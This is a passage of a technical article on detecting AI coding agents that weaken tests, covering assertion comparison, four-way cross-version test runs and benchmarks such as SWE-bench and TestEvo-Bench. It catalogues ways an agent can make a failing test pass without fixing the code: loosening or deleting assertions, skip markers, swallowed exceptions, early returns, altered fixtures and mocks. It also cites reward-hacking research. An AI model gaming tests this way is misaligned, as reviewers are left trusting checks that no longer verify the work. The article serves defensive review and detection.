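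The most direct evidence of weakening is a modified test that had a check of its own before the edit and none afterwards. This happened to 458 tests in agent-supported pull requests (0.79% of those modified) and 1,658 in human-authored ones (0.49%). In the model for a typical repository, however, the odds were much lower for agents (odds ratio 0.008). Milanese and colleagues trust neither figure, because the losses are concentrated in a few projects. In seven repositories agents lost checks clearly more often than people, and in none clearly less often. Some of the lost checks may have moved into helper methods. The data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than people do, and a reviewer learns more from the project's own record than from either average.

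### Why the pooled figures mislead

The earlier figure of about 60% of pull requests changing test code, with or without an agent, pools all the repositories. Within a typical repository, 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests changed test code, compared with 45.8% of human-authored ones, an odds ratio of 1.65. This difference doesn't appear in the pooled figures because agents do more of their work in projects that test less.

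An invented example shows how this can happen. In a carefully tested project, people change tests in 64 of 80 pull requests (80%) and agents in 18 of 20 (90%). In a less careful project, people change tests in 6 of 20 (30%) and agents in 40 of 80 (50%). Agents change tests more often in each project, but people do so more often overall (70% to 58%) because most of their pull requests are in the carefully tested project.

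Comparing within repositories fixes this, but the resulting average still covers very different projects. By the model's estimate, the odds ratio for changing test code lies between 0.24 and 11.33 in 95% of repositories, so agents change tests far less often than their human colleagues in some projects and far more often in others. The sample is also mostly small, young projects, with a median of three authors, so its patterns may not hold for a large company's code.

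The study includes only merged pull requests, so it leaves out the cases that matter most here. If an agent deletes an assertion and the reviewer insists on restoring it, the merged version shows no deletion. If the reviewer rejects the whole request, it never enters the data. The study therefore shows which test changes projects accept, but cannot show how often agents try to weaken tests. The restriction may also affect agent-supported and human-authored requests differently. Agent-supported requests took a median of 0.6 hours to merge, compared with 9.7 hours for human-authored ones. This could mean that they received lighter review, but the researchers did not measure how carefully reviewers read the requests.

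A reviewer who sees production code and tests in the same diff should not assume that the tests exercise the change. Dipongkor and colleagues (2026), whose results Milanese and colleagues summarize, examined 4,882 pull requests by agents in Java and Python. When a request changed both code and tests, the agent's tests increased coverage of the newly added lines in only 35.9% of cases in Java and 22.5% in Python. In Java this may be partly because existing tests already ran 61.5% of the new lines, but that explains the Python result less well, since existing tests there ran only 27.0%. Tests that don't increase coverage may still be useful, because they can check already covered lines more strictly.

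### Using co-change as evidence

These findings suggest what to look up when an agent has deleted or loosened a test:

| What the history and the links show | How to read it | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| The test has gone, and so has the method it called | Ordinary | Whether the task called for removing the method |
| The test has gone, and an earlier commit removed the method | Ordinary, a delayed clean-up | Whether the method has a replacement that needs a test |
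| A near-identical test has appeared elsewhere | Probably a move | Whether its assertions survived |
| The test is looser, and the method it calls has changed | Undecided | Whether the task permits what the test now accepts |
| The test is looser, and nothing it runs has changed | No visible reason for the edit | Whether the test was already wrong, or depends on something outside the code |

Deleting tests along with the code they cover is common, but it can hide a fault. Suppose an agent cannot get the gift-wrapping feature to work and removes both the feature and its tests. These deletions would fall into the same category as nine in ten of those that Bhatta and colleagues classified, because that category includes any test whose production code was deleted, whether or not anyone wanted the code deleted. The reviewer then has to check whether the production code should have been removed,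 and is more likely to notice the missing feature there than in the tests.

A loosened test with no linked change deserves more attention, even though unlinked edits are very common. In a typical repository, 53% of human-authored pull requests that changed both tests and production code modified at least one test without a detected link, and only 26% modified a linked one. None of these studies counted how often unlinked edits loosen a test, so their data don't show how unusual such edits are.

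By definition, a legitimate test update requires a change in behaviour that the test checks, so an edit without one is suspect. If an agent raises the shipping threshold and also widens the tolerance in a sales tax test, but the tax code and everything it calls are unchanged, nothing in the task explains the wider tolerance. There could still be an innocent reason, such as a test that fails at random or a new version of an outside library that rounds differently. An agent that knows of such a reason can state it for a reviewer to check.

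In the shipping task, the links don't distinguish legitimate test updates from weakening. Edits A, B, C and D all count as linked because all the edited tests call the `shipping` function, which the task changes. The link shows that the production code behind the test changed, but not whether the result for an order of 20 was supposed to change, which is what separates edit D from a correct update.

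When weakenings are rare, most unusual test edits can still be legitimate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 test edits are weakenings, and that an unusual feature appears in half of the weakenings and 5% of the legitimate edits. The feature then flags 10 weakenings and 49 legitimate edits, so about five out of six flagged edits are legitimate. The repository studies help estimate how often a feature occurs overall, but not how often it occurs in weakenings, because none of them sorted edits into legitimate ones and weakenings.

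Common practice is also a poor standard of correctness. Developers removed passing tests that had been catching faults, and in half of the projects Levin and Yehudai studied, they fixed at least 75% of bugs without any test changes in the same commit. A model trained to score edits by how closely they resemble this history would not penalize an agent for fixing a bug without adding a test. It might well give edit A a low score, because developers rarely repair a test by changing its expected value.

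## Comparing the assertions before and after an edit

To tell whether an edited test checks less, a tool has to compare the test's assertions before and after the edit, because the project's history can show only that the edit is unusual. The tool can do this without running any code. It pairs each old assertion with its new counterpart and works out which accepts more results. This approximates comparing the tests' acceptance sets, since no tool can try a test on every possible version of a program.

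### From two files to a list of changes

The tool first parses the old and new test files into syntax trees. A syntax tree represents the structure of code, such as which function a statement calls and with what arguments, and leaves out spacing and comments. The tool should read whole files, because a diff may not show that an unchanged assertion is now inside a new `if` block.

It then matches each old test with its new version. Milanese and colleagues matched Java tests by signature (the name and parameter types) and used the tool RefactoringMiner to find those that developers had renamed or moved. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (2024) explains that RefactoringMiner compares every pair of leftover methods statement by statement and keeps the best match. *Test Code Refactoring Unveiled* (2023) gives the tool's precision (the share of its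 reports that are right) as 99.8% and its recall (the share of real cases it finds) as 97.6%. Those figures are for recognizing restructured code in general. In the study of test deletions by Bhatta and colleagues, the automatic tool missed 38% of the false deletions, so matching tests can be much less reliable in practice.

Next, the tool lists the assertions in each test. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a classifier for Python that collects every `assert` statement and every call to a known assertion function. If a statement joins two conditions with "and", the tool should list them separately so it can detect the removal of either one. This is rarely necessary, because only 2.0% of the 8,139 `assert` statements in that study contained a compound condition. Milanese and colleagues also counted expected exceptions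 and checks that a test had called a mock, since these can make a test fail too.

Assertions that the tool doesn't recognize are a bigger problem, because an edit can remove them without the tool reporting it. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that 11.58% of agents' assertions matched none of its patterns, compared with 1.46% of people's. The paper interprets this as a lack of discipline in agents' tests, but part of the gap may come from the list of patterns, which leaves out Python's plain `assert`, the normal form in pytest.

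The tool then pairs the old and new assertions. *SpecGuard* (2026), which uses a language model to translate disputed assertions into the proof language Lean, allows the model to pair only assertions that correspond and forbids it from using one assertion to create several cases. If an assertion exists in only one version, the model must record it as absent from the other. Without that rule, a tool could pair a deleted assertion with an unrelated new one and report the deletion as a harmless replacement.

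Two assertions correspond if they check the same result for the same input. The input may be on another line, as in this test:

```python
def test_free_delivery():
    total = 55
    assert shipping(total) == 0
```

If an agent changes `total` from 55 to 80, the assertion looks the same but checks a different order, so the tool has to substitute the value of `total` into each version of the assertion before comparing them.

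Finally, it gives each old assertion one of five labels. Four (unchanged, tightened, loosened and replaced) come from comparing the acceptance sets of the old assertion and its counterpart, as described earlier. The fifth, removed, means the old assertion has no counterpart.

New assertions without an old counterpart need no such label, because adding an assertion to a test can't make the test accept more.

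### Which assertions are stronger

One assertion implies another if every result that passes the first also passes the second. The first is stronger if the reverse is not true. This gives a partial order, which means that some pairs have no order at all. These are common cases:

| Stronger assertion | Weaker assertion | Why the first implies the second |
|---|---|---|
| equals 5 | is one of 5 and 6 | The set contains 5 |
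| equals 5 | lies between 0 and 10 | The range contains 5 |
| equals 5 | is not null | 5 is not null |
| is within 0.001 of 5 | is within 0.1 of 5 | The wider interval contains the narrower one |
| equals the list 3, 7, 9 | contains 3, 7 and 9 in any order | The given order is one of the possible orders |
| message equals "invalid total" | message contains "total" | The full message contains that word |
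| raises a `ValueError` | raises any exception | A `ValueError` is an exception |

The expected value matters as well as the type of assertion. TestSeal, an open-source tool that looks for weakened Python tests, gives the example of changing `assert total == Decimal("19.99")` to `assert total`. The new assertion passes for any value that Python treats as true, including 19.99 and every other number except 0. Changing `assert shipping(55) == 0` to `assert shipping(55)` is a replacement, because the new assertion rejects 0, the old expected value.

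Tolerances can be compared with a little arithmetic. Suppose the old assertion accepts any number within *e* of *c*, and the new one accepts any number within *f* of *d*. The old assertion implies the new one exactly when

|*c* − *d*| + *e* ≤ *f*

An edit from "within 0.001 of 5" to "within 0.1 of 5.05" is a loosening, even though the expected value has changed, because the new interval (4.95 to 5.15) contains the old one (4.999 to 5.001). An edit from "within 0.1 of 5" to "within 0.1 of 5.15" is a replacement, because the two intervals only partly overlap.

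Other pairs have no order because their conditions check different things. "The list has three elements" and "the list contains 7" each accept lists that the other rejects. Assertions that expect different exact values, such as 5 and 6, are also unordered.

Sometimes an order exists but the tool can't find it. If the new expected value comes from a function call, a tool that only reads code may be unable to determine it. The tool should then mark the pair as undecided, because calling it a replacement would suggest that the two values had been compared.

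An edit can also change an assertion's form without changing its strength. CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, has a rule called *Imprecise assert* that recommends replacing general assertions such as `assertTrue(a >= b)` with specific ones such as `assertGreaterEqual(a, b)`. The specific form accepts the same values but gives a clearer message when the test fails. A tool that ranks assertions by name would wrongly report this edit as a tightening and the reverse edit as a loosening.

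### Weakening a test without touching its assertions

Many edits weaken a test but leave the assertion line exactly as it was. In the shipping task, these edits could all make the outdated test for 55 appear to pass, or stop its failure from counting:

| Change | Example | What the tool has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Skip marker | The test no longer runs | Markers on the test, its class and its file |
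| Expected-failure marker | The test runs, but its failure doesn't count | The same markers |
| Swallowed exception | A `try` block around the assertion hides the failure | The code that encloses the assertion |
| Early return | The test ends before the assertion if the cost isn't 0 | Every path that leads to the assertion |
| Fewer parameter cases | The row for 55 disappears from the test's list of inputs | The list of inputs |
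| Altered fixture | The prepared order rises from 55 to 80 | Fixtures and shared fields |
| Altered helper | A shared checking function changes from "equals" to "at least" | The functions that the test calls |
| New mock | A stand-in for `shipping` always returns 0 | The code that installs mocks |

Swallowed exceptions work because Python signals a failed assertion by raising an exception. The following test still contains the exact check for 0, but a wrong shipping cost can no longer make it fail:

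```python
def test_free_delivery():
    try:
        assert shipping(55) == 0
    except Exception:
        pass
```

Parameter cases are easy to miss because one assertion can check many inputs. A test might apply `assert shipping(total) == cost` to a list of forty orders, so deleting one order removes a check without changing the test body. The tool can catch the deletion by treating each order as a separate test.

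TestSeal has rules for several of these changes, including skip and expected-failure markers, swallowed exceptions, and mocks that replace the code under test. It has no separate rules for early returns, missing parameter cases or altered fixtures. Its developer rates the rule for mocks as medium confidence and the rule for regenerated snapshots as low confidence, because both changes are often legitimate.

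Tools that analyze only syntax can miss other changes. *Rule Coverage Gaps*, the documentation of a plugin that detects weak tests, lists several that the plugin misses. For instance, the plugin doesn't analyze a project's own assertion functions, or detect when a test sets the expected value to the actual result and then compares the two. Like the scikit-learn example described earlier, such an assertion can't fail. To catch it, a tool has to trace values through the code as well as compare the structure of the assertions.

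### The four edits to the shipping tests

In the shipping tests, the comparison labels the assertion for 55 as replaced in edit A, loosened in edit B (because "equals 0" implies "at least 0"), and removed in edit C. This separates edits B and C from edit A without running anything or reading the task description.

Edit D also produces only replacements, so the comparison doesn't distinguish it from edit A. A reviewer who sees the new value for an order of 20 can usefully ask why that cost changed. But if the task had been to raise the delivery fee to 6, the correct edit would also have replaced that value.

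The "replaced" label also covers very loose tests, such as the earlier one that accepts any cost greater than 0. The tool should therefore also report whether each replacement changes an exact check into an inexact one. This would flag that test but not edit A or D. It would also flag some legitimate edits, such as a test update for a new feature that returns a random discount between 1 and 10.

### Two false alarms

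Suppose an agent tidies the shipping tests, after edit A, by moving their shared assertion into a helper:

```python
def check(total, cost):
    assert shipping(total) == cost

def test_order_of_20():
    check(20, 5)
```

A tool that looks only inside the test methods will report that the tests for 20, 55 and 80 have lost their assertions. All three reports are false alarms. For example, `check(20, 5)` still requires a cost of exactly 5.

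To avoid the mistake, the tool can replace each call to the helper with the helper's body. With `total` set to 20 and `cost` set to 5, the assertion becomes `shipping(20) == 5`, which matches the old one. The tool can also detect real weakening this way. If the agent later changes `==` to `>=` in `check`, all three tests become looser, even though none of the test methods has changed.

Helpers are common enough for this to matter. Milanese and colleagues found that 24.8% of the new tests they analyzed in human-authored pull requests called a helper, compared with 20.6% in agent-supported ones. A helper may also be in another file or an outside library, so the tool needs access to more than the changed test file.

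The other false alarm comes from splitting a test. The old version has three assertions in one method:

```python
def test_shipping():
    assert shipping(20) == 5
    assert shipping(55) == 5
    assert shipping(80) == 0
```

The agent splits `test_shipping` into three methods with one assertion each. If the tool can match an old test with only one new test, it will pair `test_shipping` with one of the three and report that the other two assertions are missing. If it matches by name alone, all three assertions will seem to be missing, because `test_shipping` no longer exists.

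The remedy is to search the whole new suite for an assertion before reporting it as removed. Here, that search finds all three assertions unchanged. The split also makes failures easier to read, because the old test stopped at its first failed assertion.

This wider search needs SpecGuard's rule against using an assertion twice. In the earlier example, the agent changes the original test's input from 55 to 80 and keeps the expected cost of 0. The new suite then contains two identical checks of an order of 80. The old check of that order can match only one of them, so the check for 55 has no match and the tool reports it as missing.

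Splitting a test is riskier when its assertions depend on one another. If a test adds an item to a basket, checks the total, adds another item and checks again, the second check depends on the first item still being there. The separate tests have to recreate that state, and comparing the assertion lines won't show whether they do. *Automated Unit Test Refactoring* (2024) evaluates a tool that makes such changes automatically. The researchers checked that the rewritten tests compiled and passed. Because it is hard to establish that two tests behave the same, they also had GPT-4o compare the old and new versions and reviewed its answers by hand.

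### What "All Smoke, No Alarm" counted

A cheaper method is to look for assertions only in the lines that an agent added. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, did this on a large scale. They examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in 2,807 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. For each test file in a pull request, they joined the changes from all its commits into one patch, which gave them 86,156 patches. They then searched the added lines for the assertion patterns of widely used testing frameworks and placed each patch in one of eight categories:

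| Code | What the added lines contain | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | No assertion pattern | Weak |
| W2 | Only checks that something exists or is not null | Weak |
| W3 | Only true-or-false assertions that compare no value | Weak |
| W4 | Only checks on calls to mocks | Weak |
| W5 | Only snapshot comparisons | Weak |
| S1 | A value comparison, such as equality | Strong |
| S2 | A check of an error, a type or the contents of a collection | Strong |
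| S3 | At least two different kinds of strong check | Strong |

Most of the patches (80.2%) fell into the five weak categories. To check the categories, two of the researchers independently labeled 384 patches. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic classifier matched the human labels on 86.7% of these patches. Its errors don't necessarily change the 80.2% figure, because a patch labeled W1 instead of W2, for example, still counts as weak. Counting mocks and snapshots as strong would change that figure by less than one percentage point.

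The figure still doesn't measure how often tests are weakened, because that requires comparing each old test with the new one, and Banik and colleagues looked only at what the new lines contained. If an agent adds an order of 59 to the list of inputs for the shipping tests, the patch is a single line without an assertion, so it belongs in W1 even though the suite now checks more. The PMD repair described earlier would also count as W1, because the developers changed how the test called the program and left its assertion alone.

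The categories can also make a weakening look strong. Edit B adds a line with a numerical comparison, which meets the definition of S1. The new lines in edits A and D also meet it. A patch that only deletes assertions adds no lines and would be W1, but so would many harmless patches.

Banik and colleagues report new files separately because a modified file may already contain assertions outside the patch. In new files, the share of patches with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. These figures are a better measure of how well agents write tests, because the patch contains the whole file. But a new file without assertions doesn't weaken the existing suite. It just adds little protection beyond checking that the code runs without crashing.

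Milanese and colleagues found far fewer empty tests. In agent-supported pull requests, 6.4% of the added test methods had no explicit check of their own, compared with 10.6% in human-authored ones. They looked at complete test methods in merged Java pull requests, while Banik and colleagues looked at added lines in many languages and included unmerged pull requests. The studies also cover different periods. Banik's data end in July 2025, and Codex accounts for 65% of the pull requests, so neither result is a general rate for today's agents.

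### How accurate these detectors are

No published study appears to measure the precision and recall of assertion comparison on real test edits with independent human labels. TestSeal labels five of its eight rules high-confidence, but its documentation gives no measured error rates. It warns that a finding may be a legitimate refactoring, and by default findings don't block a change.

The closest published figures are for Swarm Orchestrator, a tool that looks for shortcuts in agents' pull requests, including removed assertions and weakened tests. According to devops-actions' *Falsifying Swarm Orchestrator* (2026), a copy of the tool's release notes, the developers inserted 300 known faults into real pull requests and the tool caught 253 of them (84%). The faults covered twelve categories, but not all of them involved tests. Two categories, one of them a form of cheating with mocks, had no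 pattern that the tool could look for in the code. It caught none of the 50 faults in those categories until the developers added a language model as a judge, and then it caught 20.

Its precision is less clear. In a pilot with 18 pull requests, the tool produced 0.11 false alarms per request, or about two. The same release notes say that its structural checks flag too many normal pull requests at scale, and that none has reached the 90% precision required to block a change on its own. An AI labeled the larger set of 205 real pull requests, and those labels were still awaiting human review. Kinnard reports in *Catching the shortcuts AI coding agents take to look done* that the tool flagged 67 of 72 known bad pull requests. This is hard to interpret without the figure for good ones, since a tool that flags too much will also flag most of the bad ones.

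Research on reward hacking provides larger datasets, but the labels aren't always independent of the detector. For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by a small model to solve programming-competition problems. One of their simpler detectors uses 15 features from the syntax trees of the code and tests. The language model that labeled most of the attempts had access to the same features, so agreement between the detector and the labels partly reflects shared evidence. In a blind audit of 305 attempts, people assisted by a language model agreed with 97.0% of the labels, which suggests the labels are mostly sound. But none of the problems requires changing existing behaviour, so the dataset can't show how a detector would treat an edit like A.

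*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps. A screen for tampering flagged 45 steps and found 101 removed assertion lines and no added skip markers. The paper reports no case in which the original tests failed while the agent's version passed. Kim and colleagues confirmed 5.7% of their filter's alarms, but that figure does not measure how well comparing assertions works, because the filter searched for much more than changed assertions.

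A proper evaluation would need two labels for each edit, one for whether the test became looser and one for whether the task allowed it.

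## Running old and new tests on old and new code

A cross-version run separates a pull request's test changes from its production code changes, then runs both the old and new tests on both the old and new code. This shows whether a test still detects the change that the task asked for. Comparing assertions doesn't show this, although it can show that a test became looser.

### The four runs

1. Old tests on old code. These should pass. If a test already fails here, its later failures say nothing about the change.
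2. Old tests on new code. The failures show which tests the change broke.
3. New tests on old code. The failures show which edited or added tests can detect the change.
4. New tests on new code. This is the run that a pull request's test report normally shows.

The checker has to record each test's result separately, because a single failing test makes the whole suite fail. It also has to count the tests that ran, because a skipped test hasn't passed, and a run has no failures if a configuration change keeps the framework from finding any tests.

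*Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) separates tests from production code by grouping test files with their helpers and data, and source files with configuration. If the checker left an altered helper out of the third run, the new tests would run with the old helper and might fail for that reason alone.

Each test's results form a pattern:

| Old test, old code | Old test, new code | New test, old code | New test, new code | What the pattern supports |
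|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | fail | fail | pass | The change broke the test, and the edited test detects the change |
| pass | fail | pass | pass | The edited test accepts both versions, through weakening or a justified relaxation |
| pass | fail | no test | no test | Nothing has replaced the broken test |
| pass | pass | fail | pass | The edited test detects a change that the old one missed |
| pass | pass | pass | pass | Tidying, an extra check, or weakening of a test that wasn't failing |
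| no test | no test | fail | pass | An added test detects the change |
| no test | no test | pass | pass | An added test checks behaviour that stayed the same, or checks nothing |
| pass | compile error | any result | pass | The old test can no longer call the program and needed some edit |
| any result | any result | compile or import error | pass | The new test needs something that the old code lacks, so there is no comparison |
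| fail | any result | any result | any result | The test was failing before the change |
| any result | any result | any result | fail | The work is unfinished, the test is wrong, or its result is unreliable |

Some of these patterns also narrow down how the acceptance set changed. If the old test fails on the new code and the edited test passes, the edited test accepts a program that the old one rejected, so the edit is a weakening or a replacement. If the old test passes on the old code and the edited test fails there, the edited test rejects a program that the old one accepted, so the edit is not a weakening. When both are true, as in the table's first row, the edit is a replacement. When all four runs pass, any kind of change is still possible.

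### The shipping edits in the four runs

The old test for an order of 55 passes on the old code and fails on the new code. With edit A, the test fails on the old code, which returns 0, and passes on the new code, which returns 5. With edit B, the test accepts both values, so it passes on both versions and no longer detects the change. With edit C, no test for 55 runs, and the remaining tests pass on both versions.

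Edit D gives the same pattern as edit A, although its fee is wrong. Its test for 55, which expects 6, and its test for 20 both fail on the old code and pass on the agent's code. A checker that counted such tests would count two for edit D and only one for edit A.

The second run helps more with edit D. With edit A's production code, only the old test for 55 fails, and the task description explains why, but with edit D's, the old test for 20 fails too, and nothing in the description explains that. The reviewer can't tell from these runs which fee the shop intended, but does get a short list of failing tests to account for.

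Cross-version runs also catch weakening that leaves the assertion line unchanged. An agent could get the outdated test for 55 to pass by swallowing the exception, returning early, changing the fixture to an order of 80, loosening a shared helper or replacing `shipping` with a mock that returns 0. In each case the edited test passes on both versions, as edit B does, so the checker doesn't need to identify which method the agent used.

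Some legitimate edits produce the same pattern. When the search function no longer has to sort its results, the relaxed test accepts the old sorted list as well as the new unsorted one. The runs also don't reveal weakening in tests that weren't failing. If an agent widens the tolerance of a sales tax test without changing the code that calculates the tax, the old and new tests both pass on both versions of the code.

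### What fail-to-pass proves

A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code is called fail-to-pass. Benchmarks made this criterion standard. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran the tests from merged pull requests before and after applying the developers' fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This and other filters reduced about 90,000 pull requests to 2,294 tasks.

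*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reversed those tasks. The agent reads a bug report and writes the tests, and the developers' fix is used to judge them. An agent succeeds if at least one of its tests is fail-to-pass and none fails on the fixed code. The best agent in the original experiments succeeded on 18.5% of a 276-task subset. Results have since improved a great deal. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) extended this to eight programming languages. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 65.29% of a 340-task subset and on 82.50% of the Python tasks in that subset.

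In these benchmarks, the new code is a fix that the project's developers accepted, whereas in an agent's pull request it is the agent's own work. A fail-to-pass result on the pull request shows that the test distinguishes the old code from the new, but it doesn't prove that the new code is correct, as edit D shows.

Xu and Wu measured how often a check passes on the agent's code but fails on a correct fix. They recorded the checks that agents ran while fixing bugs in 110 tasks, then repeated each check on the original buggy code, the agent's code and the developers' fix. Of 1,377 checks that failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's code, 370 (26.9%) failed on the developers' fix. Some of these checks may contain a mistake like edit D. Others may only test for a detail that the task left open, such as the exact wording of an error message, so the figure isn't an error rate for the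 agents.

A test that passes on one correct solution can also give wrong results on other solutions. *TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran agents' tests on ten programs per task: the reference solution, four other correct ones and five wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1, the best model, wrote tests that met the usual criterion, failing on the starting code and passing on the reference, in 59.67% of tasks. Its tests gave the right result on all ten programs in only 28.00% of tasks. So in more than half of the tasks where its tests met the usual criterion, they gave the wrong result on at least one other program. Getting all ten right is a demanding standard, and the programs were labeled correct or wrong using existing test suites that may contain mistakes. Even so, one correct program is clearly too small a sample for evaluating a test.

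Most of the six model configurations that Li and colleagues compare in detail wrote tests that were better at rejecting wrong programs than at accepting correct alternatives. GLM 5.3's tests rejected 86.33% of the wrong programs but accepted only 50.33% of the correct alternatives. A reviewer who checks only whether tests are too loose would miss that tests like these are too strict.

Agents' own tests are still useful evidence. Mündler and colleagues had an agent write both fixes and tests, and kept only the fixes that passed all the generated tests. Of the fixes they kept, 47.8% were correct, more than double the share before filtering, but they kept only 20% of all the correct fixes.

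### Failures for the wrong reason

A test can fail on the old code without checking anything about the change. Suppose an agent puts the new threshold in a constant called `FREE_FROM` and imports that constant in the test file. The old code has no such constant, so Python stops at the import and runs none of the tests in the file. If the same pull request contains edit B, the test that edit B loosened appears to be fail-to-pass.

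In *SWE-Factory*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this pattern "error2pass". They labeled tasks automatically, using only the exit code, a number that shows whether a test run succeeded. Of the 778 tasks that this method labeled fail-to-pass, 60 were error2pass, and these were its only false positives. In one, from the Python library attrs, the fix added a function named `to_bool`, which the new tests imported. Without the fix, the import error stopped the run before any test started. With the fix, all 21 tests passed, but these results don't show which tests would have detected the change.

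Compiled languages have the same problem. According to *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026), a Java test that uses a class or function missing from the old code causes a build error instead of a test failure.

The remedy is to read the failure message. In the shipping task, a useful message shows that the function returned 0 when the test expected 5. An import or compile error should count as "no comparison", as Xu and Wu do. Such an error doesn't make the test suspicious, since a test for a new function can't run on code that lacks it. If only one test needs the new name, importing it inside that test lets the others run on the old code.

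The type of error isn't always enough to show whether a test fails for the right reason. Jimenez and colleagues removed every task whose log from before the fix contained an `ImportError` or an `AttributeError`, because such errors often mean that the tests depend on a name the fix introduced. Losing some tasks this way is acceptable for a benchmark, but a reviewer may be looking at a bug whose symptom is an `AttributeError`, in which case the test should produce that error on the old code. *Issue2Test* (2025), a system that writes tests from bug reports, has a language model judge whether a failure matches the reported problem.

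Errors that remain on the new code do less harm, because the fourth run exposes them. *Echo* (2026), a report on another system of this kind, describes generated tests that still failed after the fix because they tried to import unavailable modules. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) includes one run that stopped because pytest didn't recognize the `--no-header` option. Neither error can make a test look fail-to-pass, because that happens only when the production change removes the error.

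### Tests that fail at random

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because it depends on a network connection. Mündler and colleagues excluded 311 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks because the developers' own tests didn't pass reliably after the fix. The main causes included flaky tests, faulty test set-ups and timeouts. In some Django tasks, web requests occasionally returned a server error even though nobody had changed the related code.

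A flaky test can look fail-to-pass by chance. If it fails with probability *p* on either version, and the runs are independent, one run on each version gives that pattern with probability

*p*(1 − *p*)

A test that randomly fails one time in ten has a 9% chance of failing on the old code and passing on the new code. If the checker runs the test three times on each version and requires three failures on the old code and three passes on the new, the probability falls to about 0.07%. For a test that fails half the time, it falls from 25% to 1.6%, so a very unstable test needs more repeats.

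Repeated runs only help if they don't share the cause of the failure. Three runs during the same network outage will all fail. Each run should start in a fresh process, and the checker should alternate between runs on the old and new code.

Xu and Wu reran each check once on the agent's code and marked it flaky if it had passed the first time but failed the second. They found 15 flaky checks among 3,730. The true number is probably higher, because a test that fails one time in ten will usually pass a single rerun.

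### Tests that rightly pass on both versions

Requiring every edited or added test to be fail-to-pass would reject many legitimate changes. For each fix in SWT-Bench, developers added an average of 2.9 tests, about a third of which also passed on the old code. In the Python part of Multi-SWT-Bench, tasks had an average of 3.9 reference tests, of which 1.7 also passed on the old code. Many such tests are regression tests, which check that existing behaviour hasn't changed. The shipping test for an order of 20 is a regression test after edit A.

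Refactoring restructures code without changing its behaviour, so a pure refactoring should produce no fail-to-pass tests. If an old test fails afterwards, the refactoring has changed either how the code is called or how it behaves. A new expected value in the test would be a warning sign.

A more reasonable rule is to require at least one fail-to-pass test for each behaviour change the task calls for. When an edited test passes on both the old and new code, a reviewer can compare its assertions with the old ones. If they are as strict as before, the result is harmless. An added test has no old assertions to compare, but a mutation score can show whether it detects any faults.

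Xu and Wu's results support judging an agent's checks together. Among the comparable checks that passed on the agent's code, 46.0% also passed on the buggy code. Many of these were probably sensible regression checks, and most runs also included a check that detected the bug. But in 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a fix after collecting only checks that the buggy code would have passed.

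The researchers then tried telling agents, after each successful check, whether it also passed on the buggy code. In 13.6% of runs with this information, the agent submitted a fix backed only by checks that the buggy code would also pass, compared with 21.4% of runs where agents got only a general reminder to consider their evidence. The agents didn't fix detectably more bugs, and in a smaller trial with a second model, the extra information had no detectable benefit over the reminder. The additional test runs took a median of 11 seconds per task attempt, so the time they take is a weak reason not to run new tests on old code.

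### Four runs as labels in TestEvo-Bench

The four runs can also help sort the test changes in a project's history. Wang, Wang and Nie (2026), in *TESTEVO-BENCH*, started with 59,950 candidate pairs of test and code changes from 152 Java projects. They discarded refactorings and tests that depended on other changes in the test directory, then used the runs to define two kinds of task:

- In a test generation task, the agent writes a new test. The developers' test passes on the new code and fails or doesn't compile on the old code.
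- In a test update task, the agent repairs an existing test. The old test passes on the old code but fails or doesn't compile on the new code, and the developers' edited test passes on the new code.

This left 746 generation tasks and 509 update tasks. The runs corrected many labels that were based only on tests and code changing together. In a subset of 105 projects, 1,369 tests had changed in the same commit as the code they exercised, but the runs did not confirm that 231 of them were broken. Wang and colleagues describe most of the edits to those 231 tests as refinements, stricter assertions or optional extra coverage.

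As part of these refinements, the benchmark removes edited tests whose old version passes on the new code, according to the paper's appendix. Elsewhere, the paper says it removes those whose old version passes on the old code. This must be a slip, because the task definition requires the old test to pass on the old code, so the filter would remove every update task.

The best agents, which used Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.5% of generation tasks and 74.6% of update tasks. Newer models have since replaced both. The two figures measure different things. A generated test has to pass on the new code and fail on the old code. Between 17.4% and 19.9% of the agents' generated tests passed on both, even though the instructions asked for tests that would fail if somebody reverted the change.

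This criterion can admit weak edits because an updated test only has to pass on the new code. In one task, developers added a date and time to the text that describes a trading bot's status, and updated a test to expect the new field. An agent could instead assert that the text isn't empty, and the benchmark would count this as a success, as it would Edit B. The instructions tell agents to keep exercising the old behaviour where it is still relevant, but the success rate doesn't measure whether they did. The 74.6% figure therefore measures how often agents got a broken test to pass, and some of those tests may check less than before.

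Requiring updated tests to fail on the old code would catch edit B, but it would also reject the relaxed search test. And it would miss weak edits to any test whose function calls have changed, because those tests often can't compile on the old code.

### Stale tests and agents that follow failures

A cross-version run starts with tests that somebody has edited or that the change has broken. It gives no signal for a stale test, because a stale test still passes. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, the paper behind the jsoup example, measures how well agents find such tests. Its benchmark, TEBench, contains 314 tasks from ten Java projects, with three versions of each project: the state before a commit, an intermediate version with the new code and the old tests, and the state after the full commit. The agent starts from the intermediate version and has to work out which tests need attention.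 The developers' own edits serve as the answer key:

- A breaking test fails or doesn't compile on the new code, and the developers repaired it.
- A stale test passes on the new code, but the developers changed it anyway to reflect the new behaviour.
- A missing test is one that the developers added.

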